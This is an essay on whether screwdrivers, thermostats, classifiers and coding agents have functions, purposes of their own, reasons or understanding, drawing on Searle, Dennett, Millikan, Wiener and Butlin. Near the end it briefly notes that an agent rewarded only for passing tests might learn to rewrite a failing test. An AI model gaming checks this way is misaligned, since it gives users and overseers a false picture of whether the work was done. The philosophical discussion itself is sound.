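# Can a Tool Have Reasons? Screwdrivers, Neural Networks and Understanding What an Output Is For

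## What is being asked about screwdrivers and neural networks

The tool analogy is an argument about whether artificial intelligence understands anything. People who use it compare a neural network, the kind of computer program behind chatbots and image recognition, with a simple instrument such as a screwdriver. In steps it goes like this:

1. A screwdriver transforms a push and a twist into a turned screw.
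2. A screwdriver understands nothing.
3. A neural network only transforms inputs into outputs.
4. Therefore a neural network understands nothing.

The view of tools behind step 2 is old and common. *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (Crul, 2023) describes tools as "devoid of desire and intent". Crul labels the paragraph containing that phrase "co-authored by a human", so a machine presumably wrote the rest of the paragraph. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) classes AI as a tool because machines currently lack forethought, intentionality and the capacity to regulate and reflect on their own conduct. Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who holds that AI is an agent. Harari repeated the claim at Davos in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he described AI there as "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut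 salad or commit murder.

The argument is invalid as it stands. A pharmacist turns a prescription into a bag of medicine and understands a good deal about both, so turning inputs into outputs can't be why a screwdriver understands nothing. The argument depends on the word "only" in step 3. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, Cappelen and Dever (2025) treat the move from "it is an X" to "it is just an X" as a fallacy. For example, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is not just that, because it is also worth a hundred dollars.

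They also consider a sceptic who adds the premise that the X features, such as statistical text prediction, fully explain everything the system does. They reply first that nobody has produced such an explanation, for language models or for brains. Their second reply is that if "everything the system does" leaves out understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has assumed her conclusion. The first reply seems right, but the second is too quick. A sceptic can describe the behaviour in words that both sides accept ("it printed a working correction"), explain that, and then argue that there is nothing left for understanding to explain. This argument wouldn't assume its conclusion, but it would still require the explanation that nobody has.

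A premise about why the screwdriver understands nothing could repair the argument, given some reason to think the network is like the screwdriver in that respect. One candidate is that the screwdriver serves other people's ends, but a ship's look-out also serves the helmsman's end, and he understands why the helmsman wants to hear about rocks. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, Hilarius Bookbinder recalls a passage in which Aristotle counts the look-out as a living tool of the helmsman and the rudder as a lifeless one.

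Another possible objection is that the screwdriver cannot have reasons because it is only a mechanism. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Where the phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs, the mechanism is whatever mediates between them. The greenhouse effect has a mechanism, and presumably so does the pharmacist's reading of a prescription, so anyone who relies on this premise has to explain why her nerve cells do not prevent her from having reasons. Another premise is that machines handle signs without their meanings, like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers Chinese messages from a rulebook and knows no Chinese. Each of these premises needs its own defence, which the comparison with the screwdriver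 does not provide.

### Four questions and five cases

The conclusion is unclear as well. Somebody who says that a thing "understands nothing" may be answering no to any of these:

- Does it have a function, something that it is for?
- Does it have a purpose of its own, an end that it pursues itself, as opposed to one that others pursue by means of it?
- Does it act for reasons?
- Does it understand why anyone wants its output?

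The answers differ once we consider other machines besides the screwdriver. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a contact, which starts the boiler. When the room warms, the strip straightens and the boiler stops. A pocket calculator turns the key presses 7 × 8 into the figure 56. A loan classifier is a neural network that takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates the chance of default as a number between 0 and 1. The bank refuses applicants whose number is too high. A language model, a network that produces text, can work as a coding agent. For example, when a shop owner types that her website charges sales tax twice, the agent searches the program's files, changes some lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, it changes the lines again, and it then reports that the fault is gone.

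All five have a function. Searle says a screwdriver's function comes entirely from the people who make and use it. Whether or not he is right about functions in general, someone designed each of these five for a use.

Whether any of these tools has a purpose of its own is a separate question. Hardly anyone thinks the screwdriver or the calculator does. The thermostat counteracts every departure from 19 degrees, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, but the householder chose that temperature and she is the one who feels the cold. The loan classifier outputs its number and stops. The coding agent keeps working after failed tests and changes its approach, much as a hired programmer would, and people disagree over whether this makes the goal its own or leaves it entirely the shop owner's. Harari's comparison with a knife does not help answer the question, since a thermostat also switches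 the boiler "by itself".

### Acting for a reason

The word "reason" can simply mean an explanation of why something happened. For example, the reason the screwdriver slipped is that its tip was worn. There is a reason in this sense for practically anything that happens, including the classifier's output of 0.67, so finding one doesn't settle whether a tool can have reasons.

Philosophers of action usually mean something narrower by "reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone in fact acts. In an example adapted from the entry, a woman hoovers at six in the morning. She knows she has normative reasons to hoover now, because the house needs it today and she will have no time later. But her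 motivating reason is that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. The hoovering would have looked and sounded the same if she had done it because the carpet was dirty.

An act can be what the normative reasons favour without being done for those reasons. If a loan applicant cannot repay, the bank has good reason to refuse the loan, and the classifier's high number fits that reason. It does not follow that the classifier responds to it as a reason. Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent at least to believe the consideration she acts on, and some require her to know it. An influential further condition is that she must take the consideration to favour the act. Critics object that animals and small children may act for reasons without being able to represent anything as good. The thermostat and the calculator clearly fail the stricter conditions. For the coding agent,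 much depends on whether it has beliefs, and *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes it as controversial whether current AI systems have any.

### Understanding why, and being about something

Understanding why something is true takes more than knowing that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a reliable source tells someone that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she will keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull and the rising water are connected. Alison Hills calls the missing ability "cognitive control", which means being able to work with the connection and draw inferences from it. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the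 others.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding why something is so takes a special ability. Kareem Khalifa thinks it takes only the ordinary testing of explanations, and Stephen Grimm points out that a host who hears the single word "traffic" seems to understand at once why her guest is late. Since the dispute is partly over how much understanding is enough, it is reasonable to treat understanding why as a matter of degree. It means grasping how something depends on its grounds well enough to explain it and to handle changed cases.

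The tool analogy concerns whether a system understands the purpose of its output, as distinct from the output's subject matter. The calculator shows 56 whether someone is counting tiles or eggs, and nothing inside it differs between the two cases. The loan classifier receives no information about why banks want their money back. The coding agent is harder to classify. If the shop owner asks why she might want the fault fixed, it can write a sensible paragraph about overcharged customers. Suppose she then mentions that the shop is closing for good tonight. Someone who understood why she wanted the fix would see that it hardly matters any more, and that she badly needs a list of the customers she owes refunds. If the agent proposed the list, that would be some evidence of understanding, though people disagree about how much.

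In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, the state of mind that leads to action. A fear of dogs, for example, is about dogs, but people don't have it on purpose. Margaryan's list of what machines lack includes "intentionality", but she seems to mean acting deliberately. The calculator's 56 is about a number, at least in the sense that people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and contrast it with original intentionality, which doesn't depend on an interpreter. Neither kind would show that the calculator does anything on purpose.

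### How engineers build and train a neural network

A neural network is a large arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers in it. In 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* a neuron is simply "a thing that holds a number", and the network is a collection of these linked in layers. The first layer holds the input. Each neuron in a later layer gets its number from the layer before by multiplying each of those numbers by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. For two inputs *x* and *y*, Reitinger, in *Neural Networks*, writes out the sum as

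bias + (*x* × weight₁) + (*y* × weight₂)

and a further step, the activation function, turns this sum into the neuron's output.

Suppose a loan classifier has a single neuron, with weights of −2 for income and 3 for debt and a bias of −0.5. These figures are invented. On a scale from 0 to 1, an applicant's income is 0.6 and her debt is 0.8. The sum is −0.5 − 1.2 + 2.4 = 0.7, which a standard S-shaped activation function turns into 0.67, a 67 per cent chance of default. But this applicant comes from the bank's old files, and she repaid, so the right output was 0 and the error is 0.67. Lowering the weight on debt from 3 to 2.9 reduces the output, and therefore the error, to 0.65.

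Training repeats such steps many times. In each step, a program uses calculus to find the direction to move every weight to reduce the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to more examples. The weights start at random values, as DeepLearning.AI's introduction *Neural Networks* explains, and the program keeps adjusting them until the network performs the task. According to Scientific American, what the network has learned then lies in the strength of many connections rather than at specific locations. This is one reason the network is opaque, meaning that a person does not know or cannot follow its relevant workings.

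The error depends on whether the output was right, not on what made it right. A researcher in Google's *Ask a Techspert* imagines a network that perfectly separates cats from dogs in photographs where every cat is on a couch and every dog is in a park. The network may have learned to tell couches from grass. Its error on those photographs would be as low as if it had learned to tell the animals apart.

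Engineers train a language model in the same way on a different task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The blogger segyges stresses that engineers always know a training objective like this one and can write it down. But the objective is a quantity that the engineers' program reduces by changing weights, so knowing it doesn't settle whether the finished network has predicting text, or anything else, as its own purpose.

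Developers usually then train the model by reward. The model writes several answers, people or automatic checks such as software tests score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To turn the model into an agent, developers place it in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input text. The model continues from there, perhaps with another command, until it writes a final report.

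"The coding agent" is therefore more than a network, and anyone who asks whether it understands has to say what "it" refers to. Chen and colleagues distinguish a general type of system, a particular trained model, a trained model with tools or other resources, and a larger unit that can include the human user. A unit that includes the user can count as understanding something merely because the user does, just as a carpenter and a screwdriver together understand shelves because the carpenter does.

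### Which evidence bears on which question

A high test score is not enough to answer these questions. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air friction, and gets 76 per cent. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in performance will favour LOOK-UP, but someone who treats performance as a sign of something inside the system can favour EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues endorse neither account. The case for EQUATION seems stronger for understanding why, because changing its value of *g* lets it predict a fall on the Moon, while LOOK-UP's table provides no way to do this.

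We learn what a thing is for from the record of who designed it, who uses it and how it came about, and no measurement inside a network could replace that record. To decide whether it has a purpose of its own, we first need a conceptual argument about what would make a purpose its own, and only then evidence from behaviour, such as whether it finds another way when the usual one is blocked. A single act is weak evidence about reasons. The woman with the hoover would make the same noise on either motive, so we would want to know whether she still hoovers at six when the neighbour is away. Experimenters can likewise vary the considerations in a network's input, and they can also intervene on its internal states and watch the output. Answers to changed cases are the most direct evidence of understanding why, and measurements inside the network may show whether something closer to LOOK-UP or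 to EQUATION produced the answers. A model's own explanation is evidence about its reasons or understanding only if it describes what produced the output, and is otherwise confabulation, however sincere it sounds. How readily people speak of a machine's reasons is mainly evidence about people.

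## Where a tool's purpose comes from

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle calls a feature of an object intrinsic if the object would have it without any conscious observers. A feature is observer-relative if the object has it only because conscious beings make it, use it or regard it in a certain way. Searle's example, quoted in Kroes's *Screwdriver Philosophy* (2003), is a screwdriver. Its mass and its composition of wood fibres and metal alloy are intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only relative to the people who made it or use it. Searle holds that no function is intrinsic to anything.

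An observer-relative claim can still be a matter of fact rather than opinion. The fact that the object is a screwdriver consists partly in what people do, but anyone who denies it is wrong.

According to Searle, when X has the function of doing Y, X and Y belong to a larger system partly defined by purposes, goals or values. X also ought to do Y, and malfunctions if it doesn't. A river wears away its bank, but this is only an effect, so a river that stops doing it has not malfunctioned. A screwdriver with a tip too soft to turn any screw is a faulty screwdriver. Searle applies this even to the heart. He thinks biologists can say that hearts are for pumping blood only because they take survival for granted as a value.

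The "ought" here is weak. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, allows functions only the kind of norm that connects means with ends: if you want the end, you ought, other things being equal, to take the means. The soft tip gives the owner a reason to buy another screwdriver, but it doesn't give the screwdriver a reason to do anything.

Searle also distinguishes functions by what it takes to perform them. A screwdriver turns screws because of its shape and hardness, but a five-dollar bill pays for lunch only because people accept it as money, which Searle calls a status function. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about the book, Smith and Searle (2003) discuss an object in Searle's hand that is both a piece of paper and a dollar bill. Searle says these are two different facts about one object. The loan classifier has functions of both kinds. Its weights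 are enough to turn an applicant's figures into 0.67, but that number counts as a refusal only because the bank treats it as one.

### Coins, coconuts and plans

Kroes asks what is enough to make something a screwdriver. Searle writes that nobody doubts what the object is, because its physical features enable it to function as a screwdriver. But a coin can turn some screws too, and it is not a screwdriver, as Searle says in a footnote. A coin is still a coin when someone uses it to tighten a battery cover, so being physically fit for the job and being used for it are not enough. Turning screws is the proper function of a screwdriver but only an accidental function of a coin, and Kroes argues that Searle has no way to draw this distinction.

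Working only in special contexts doesn't distinguish the coin from a screwdriver, since a carpenter's screwdriver is useless on a watch and is still a screwdriver. The designer's intention might distinguish them, since someone designed the coin as money. But Kroes asks why designers should outrank makers and users, and they don't always seem to. Pipe cleaners were originally for cleaning tobacco pipes, but factories now make many of them for children's crafts.

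Kroes also considers whether calling something a screwdriver adds anything to a description of its shape. Wear shows that it does, though it would add nothing if physical fitness were all that mattered. A good screwdriver wears into a bad one and eventually into scrap. We can't tell where one stage ends and the next begins just by measuring the tip, because that depends on how well the thing has to work for somebody's purposes.

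Miller thinks that Searle's claim is either false or trivial. It is false if it means that believing something is a tool makes it one. When drugged hippies take an ice cream cone for a screwdriver, it remains a cone. Miller doubts that belief is even necessary. He imagines Robinson Crusoe building a new implement for opening coconuts and wrongly concluding that it can't work. Friday then opens coconuts with it, but he has taken hallucinogens and believes that he never succeeds. Miller concludes that the implement is an artefact although nobody believes it is. If Searle means only that people's intentions play a part in making and using tools, Miller finds this true but trivial.

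The Crusoe story is a weaker objection than it looks, because on Searle's account a faulty tool keeps its function. Crusoe can believe that his coconut opener doesn't work and still believe that it is a coconut opener. Searle had already answered an objection similar to the one about the cone, in which Smith described forged dollar bills that circulate in Albania as real ones. Searle replied that the bills are forgeries by the criteria people apply to money, and that these criteria take precedence over what people think of a particular bill.

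Whether something is a tool depends on how people use it, regardless of what is inside it. This is what remains of Searle's claim, and it may be trivial, but it explains how Aristotle's look-out can be a tool and still understand his task.

The AI researcher John Wentworth explains tools in terms of people's plans, which have gaps. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas settles on the main roads and leaves the exits and petrol stops for later, because she expects no trouble with them. Some gaps recur in many plans. Putting up a shelf, changing a battery and mending a hinge may all include undoing a screw. On Wentworth's account, a tool is something that makes a cluster of similar gaps easy to fill. This would explain why we can often learn what an unfamiliar object is for by watching someone use it once, since we already know the gap from our own plans. It would also explain why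 a screwdriver must not spit flames out of the back, since a tool has to fill its gap without disrupting the rest of the plan.

The account also suggests a partial answer to Kroes. People who leave the screws for later are counting on having a screwdriver, and hardly anyone plans to use a coin. But on this account a tool's purpose depends entirely on the planner, and the account leaves open what can be a planner. The coding agent leaves details for later steps and runs the test software when it needs to, so the test software seems to be the agent's tool as well as the shop owner's, unless planning requires a purpose of one's own.

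### Borrowed meaning

Searle treats representation as another status function. The sentence "Snow is white" is about snow because people assign it that function. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) describes the corresponding view of computers, which holds that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, like smoke signals and writing, while a person's thought that it is snowing has original intentionality.

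Users of a symbol system with derived intentionality are not free to interpret it however they like. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints apparent gibberish using fifteen symbols, all digits and arithmetical signs. The usual meanings can be redistributed among these symbols in more than a trillion ways. One reassignment he tries turns the strings into false equations, while another turns them into true ones, such as 12 × 4 = 48. The second reading is better justified than its rivals because someone who adopts it can predict what the machine will print and learn about numbers from the printout.

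Haugeland doubts the argument that computers can't understand because their meaning is borrowed. Nothing in a book responds to what is printed there, which is one reason we attribute the statements to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when the evidence went against them, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. Original intentionality, or meaning that isn't borrowed, presumably depends on how a thing is built and how it is disposed to behave in its surroundings. Haugeland finds it hard to see what such a robot would lack, though in 1981 he thought it more likely that no computer would ever behave that well.

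### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that human meaning is borrowed too. He begins with the "two-bitser", the device in an American drinks machine built to accept quarters and reject other objects. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a physical state, Q, which we might read as "this is a US quarter". Some worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put it into Q. Physically, the device is as good a detector of quarters-or-slugs as it is of quarters, so accepting a slug is an error only because the designers and owners want it to detect quarters.

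Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines accept both. In Panama, state Q is correct for a balboa and an error for a US quarter, though the device's mechanism hasn't changed. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, says the status of the very first balboa it accepts depends on how the device got there. That first acceptance is already correct if the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device for its ability to detect balboas, but it means nothing if the device arrived by mistake.

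Believers in original intentionality can accept all this about vending machines, but they deny that it holds for people. Dennett therefore asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You design a giant robot to house and protect the capsule where you will sleep until 2401. You can't foresee the dangers, so the robot has to find energy, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans. Another robot might even talk it out of protecting you. The believer has to say that the robot's intentionality is still only derived, because the robot is your artefact. But Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived, then so is ours, and that ours derives from natural selection, a process without foresight or representations.

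One reply is that what a person thinks doesn't depend on how anybody uses that person. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where a different species looks exactly like horses. When he sees one, he may wrongly think it is a horse, or he may have a new and correct thought about the other species. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which of these he thinks, however hard it is to discover, and that there was no such fact about the two-bitser. Some add that we know directly what we mean by our own words. Dennett rejects both claims. He thinks we ascribe beliefs to make sense of behaviour, and that where two interpretations of Jones do this equally well, there is nothing further to find out.

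A stronger reply concerns the word "derived". A signpost derives its meaning from people who have thoughts about towns. Natural selection has no thoughts, so the fact that it produced our minds doesn't show that their contents are derived from it. Dennett acknowledges this difficulty by asking how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. For example, hearts spread because they moved blood, not because of the rhythm of their beat.

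This answer gives believers in original intentionality much of what they wanted. A history of selection may be able to supply it, since hearts moved blood before anyone existed to interpret them. But the believers have to give up the assumption that it must start with a mind. If one mindless process produced it in animals, another might produce it in a machine.

Fred Dretske told Daniel Dennett that we could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. He thought that any function the engineers provide for in advance is only assigned, but that learning can give an internal state a function that doesn't come from them. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs the learning period to have a sharp end, because a wrong response counts as an error only after that point, and nothing marks when it comes. Dennett adds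 that if learning can do this in one lifetime, selection can do it over many generations.

Fodor's objection has less force for neural networks than for animals, because engineers often stop training on a definite date and leave the weights fixed. But it doesn't follow that a state's meaning became definite on that date.

### Functions that nobody assigned

Millikan's theory explains how a history of selection gives something a function. Roughly, the proper function of hearts is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why there are hearts now. They pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts. They also made a thumping noise, but that didn't help hearts to spread, so thumping isn't their function. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. So on this theory, something can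 malfunction even if nobody intended it to do anything.

Searle would say that nature contains only causes and survivors, and that we call the diseased heart defective because we value survival. He may be right about the word "defective". But pumping contributed to the spread of hearts in a way that thumping did not, and this was true before anyone valued anything.

The theory also explains why turning screws is the purpose of a screwdriver but not of Kroes's coin. Toolmakers keep copying screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws, but mints don't strike coins for that reason. New kinds of things are harder for the theory to explain. Dennett discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's question of whether the fins on a Stegosaurus's back were already an adaptation for cooling in the first animal to have them, if it got them by mutation. Sober is inclined to say that they weren't, although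 in later animals they were. Crusoe's coconut opener has no predecessors either, and for cases like that Millikan appeals to the maker's intention.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this way of thinking to artificial networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything in the world. They argue that if an internal state happens to carry information that helps reduce the error, training tends to preserve and strengthen that state. The state is then part of the finished network because of the information it carried, much as hearts are there because they pumped. So it has the function of carrying that information, although no engineer or user gave it that function. They attach particular importance to training on human feedback, where people can favour an answer because it is true and not just because it is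 likely as text.

Training adjusts a single network, whereas evolution works on a population of organisms that reproduce. This difference need not prevent training from establishing functions, since learning adjusts a single brain and Dretske proposed that learning can establish functions too. A more serious objection is that engineers indirectly assign every function that training produces, because they choose the measure of error. But a breeder who keeps the hens that lay the most eggs may never have heard of hormones. If her choices make a certain hormone more plentiful because it increases laying, the hormone has a function in the hen, and she can't have assigned that function without knowing about hormones.

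*Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, by Dennett, takes its title from a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin, who found it absurd that anything could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Engineers often do something similar when they train a network whose insides they could not have written by hand. But being made this way doesn't give the network a purpose of its own, since the heart also acquired its function without a designer and doesn't pursue any goals.

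### A spam filter in an insurance office

A single network can have several functions at once. Suppose a software company trains a small network to filter email. It collects 200,000 messages from office workers and labels each one "junk" if the worker pressed the junk button and "not junk" otherwise. The trained filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and messages above 0.8 go into a separate folder. The network has an internal state, P, that becomes active when a text contains urgent language such as "act now" or "final notice". Training strengthened P because the workers had pressed the junk button for most such messages.

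An insurance company then buys the filter and runs scanned letters through it. A clerk notices that high-scoring letters are often urgent, so the company answers those first. The company doesn't train the filter any further, so its weights stay the same.

A mild newsletter from the training messages, which a worker had asked for and then marked as junk by accident, scores 0.1. A letter that reads "Final notice! My roof has collapsed. Reply today" scores 0.9. A letter in which a widow politely reports her husband's death and asks what to do about his policy scores 0.1.

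| Source of the function | Function | Newsletter (0.1) | Roof letter (0.9) | Widow's letter (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Keep unwanted messages away from readers | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Training target | Match the workers' labels | Error | No label to match | No label to match |
| User (the insurer) | Put urgent letters first | Outside this use | Correct | Error |
| History of state P | Register pressing language | Correct | Correct | Correct |

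As with the balboa, whether the filter made a mistake on the roof letter depends on which function we mean. The score of 0.9 is a mistake by the designer's standard, since somebody wants to read the letter, but it is exactly what the insurer is looking for.

The newsletter shows how a training target can differ from what the designer wants. The designer would be happy with 0.1, but the training program counts it as an error and moves the weights towards calling such newsletters junk. The same thing could happen with SmartCredit, a credit-scoring network that Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine in *Making AI Intelligible*. A bank uses it to decide who should get a mortgage, but it was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given in old cases. If the assessors were wrong about some group of applicants, the network could match them perfectly and still mislead the bank. Cappelen and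 Dever add that the same initial network, with a different training set, could have become a program for working out people's political affiliation or favourite films.

The last row of the table is less certain than the others. Dennett discusses frogs, which will snap at a lead pellet tossed past them. The signal from the frog's eye is an error if it means "fly", but correct if it means "dark moving patch", in which case any error comes later. State P is ambiguous in the same way. Pressing language and junk usually came together in the training messages, so P's function may be to register either one. If its function is to register junk, its activity on the roof letter is an error after all.

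A theorist who asks when P's activity was useful will favour "junk", because P reduced the error only on messages labelled junk. Dennett would probably say that the history fits both descriptions and that no further fact decides between them. P responds to pressing language on either view, so an engineer couldn't settle the question by measuring its present activity.

The insurer could give P a new history by retraining the filter on the insurer's letters, with labels from the claims staff. If training preserved P because it helped to pick out urgent letters, P would acquire that function, even if the same words still activated it. Without retraining, the filter puts the widow's letter at the bottom of the pile, and nothing in the filter changes as a result.

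## What it takes to have a purpose of one's own

Unlike the insurer's spam filter, a thermostat responds to the effects of its own output, because the heat from the boiler reaches its metal strip. According to an influential proposal from the 1940s, a machine that corrects itself like this already has a purpose.

### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would work out where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

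Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943). They consider only an object's input (outside events that modify it) and its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings). They first set aside passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, where the energy comes from outside. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event. Some purposeful behaviour involves negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but too fast to correct once it has begun.

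Many machines fail this test. A clock has a purpose for its designer, but its movement isn't meant to end in any particular condition. A gun is useful for hitting targets, but people can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo passes. Suppose it carries two underwater microphones and a ship's engine sounds louder on the left. The rudder turns the torpedo left until both microphones pick up the same volume. Whenever the ship changes course, the difference returns and the rudder moves again, until the torpedo hits the ship. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls such machines intrinsically purposeful. Searle would presumably say that the torpedo's purpose belongs to the navy.

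The thermostat passes for the same reason as the torpedo. The loan classifier fails because it outputs 0.67 and never receives information about whether the applicant repaid. The engineers' program corrected the classifier's errors during training, but that program is no longer running when the bank uses the classifier. The coding agent passes because each test result goes back into its input and affects which lines it changes next.

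The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in Philosophy of Science (1950) that this account counts too many things as purposive. Suppose a clock's spring happens to run out on the stroke of New Year. The clock has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event, but nobody thinks this was its goal. The definition also has trouble with goals whose objects don't exist. Someone can search a drawer for matches when there are none, so there is no object for her to reach a correlation with.

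Requiring feedback would exclude the clock but not the sun. If fusion in the sun's core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The sun also supplies its own energy, yet nobody thinks it has the purpose of keeping its core at fifteen million degrees. Requiring a part for registering the temperature, which a thermostat has and the sun lacks, would exclude the sun. But "for registering" ascribes a function to the part, so the requirement relies on designers or a history of selection, and the definition was meant to use only inputs and outputs.

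Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue that if we call animals purposeful because of what we observe them do, we should say the same of machines that show the same traits. This is a fair point, but it doesn't exclude the sun. In a rejoinder, Taylor proposed that something behaves purposefully if it desires some state of affairs and behaves in a way it believes will bring that state about. That excludes the sun and the thermostat. Whether it excludes the coding agent depends on whether the agent has desires and beliefs.

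### Learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a condition stricter than feedback but less demanding than human desires and plans. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske thinks this is enough to make the pecking an action.

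Butlin thinks that meeting Dretske's conditions is not enough to have a purpose of one's own. He considers AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Training makes a certain internal pattern produce the output "panda" because that pattern occurs with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but like the heart, it has a function without pursuing a goal.

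He thinks the difference lies in how a system learns. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct output for each input and the network's output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback is a number, the reward, and the system's output helps determine its next input. An action that brings no reward now may be the only way to reach a large reward later, so the system has to learn what its actions lead to.

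One of Butlin's examples is a network that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning. For each situation it estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After every action it moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (estimated value of the action just taken)

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a game, picking up a key scores nothing, but opening a door with it scores 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of the error each time. In the first game, picking up the key produces an error of 0. Opening the door produces an error of 10, so the estimate for the door rises to 5. In the second game, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. After many games, the estimate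 for the key approaches 9, although picking it up never scores a point.

By then the system picks up the key because of what having it makes possible. Butlin holds that something has goals if and only if it learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness. The thermostat learned nothing, so it has no goals. The loan classifier resembles AlexNet, so it has none either. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze also lacks goals, even though each turn is useful for the next.

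Butlin's condition concerns how a system came to behave as it does. If engineers stop the training and fix the weights, the system keeps its goals. But if they use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first, the second network has no goals on Butlin's view, because its training was sensitive only to whether it matched the first. This is odd, since the two could behave identically in every game they play. Butlin accepts it because he thinks that goals, like functions, depend on history. If he is right, we could never tell whether a machine has goals just by watching it, and would also have to look at how its developers trained it.

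Whether a language model has goals of its own depends on how it was trained. A model that has only learned to predict text has no goals in Butlin's sense, because the text supplies the correct next word and the model's guesses during training don't affect what it reads next. When people use such a model, each word it writes becomes part of its input, but it never learned to exploit this.

The case is less clear once developers have also trained the model by reward. Butlin mentions one such model, InstructGPT, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. If a whole answer counts as one output, training on people's ratings is like learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says systems that solve such problems are not generally agents, since their choices don't change the situation they face next. If each word counts as an output, every word changes the next input and the rating rewards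 the whole sequence.

Training on complete repair jobs removes this ambiguity. Opening a file earns no reward, but its contents make the correct change possible, and the reward comes when the tests pass. A coding agent trained this way seems to meet Butlin's condition, while one built from a text predictor and well-written instructions doesn't, even if it fixes the same fault.

The goal that an agent acquires in this way may not be the one its developers intended, as some experiments with trained agents have shown. If the reward depended only on passing tests, an agent might learn to rewrite a test that fails. Butlin also says that his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and that it still needs to be tested on animals and plants. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes a little further and argues that when systems use a model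 of their surroundings to search ahead, their behaviour may reasonably be called action for reasons.

### Wanting the tests to pass

Butlin's condition doesn't require a system to represent its goal. One method he accepts records the average reward that followed each action, without representing where any action leads. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask for more, namely beliefs, desires and intentions. They are confident that language models represent the world, but much less sure that these models are disposed to act in the stable way that desires require.

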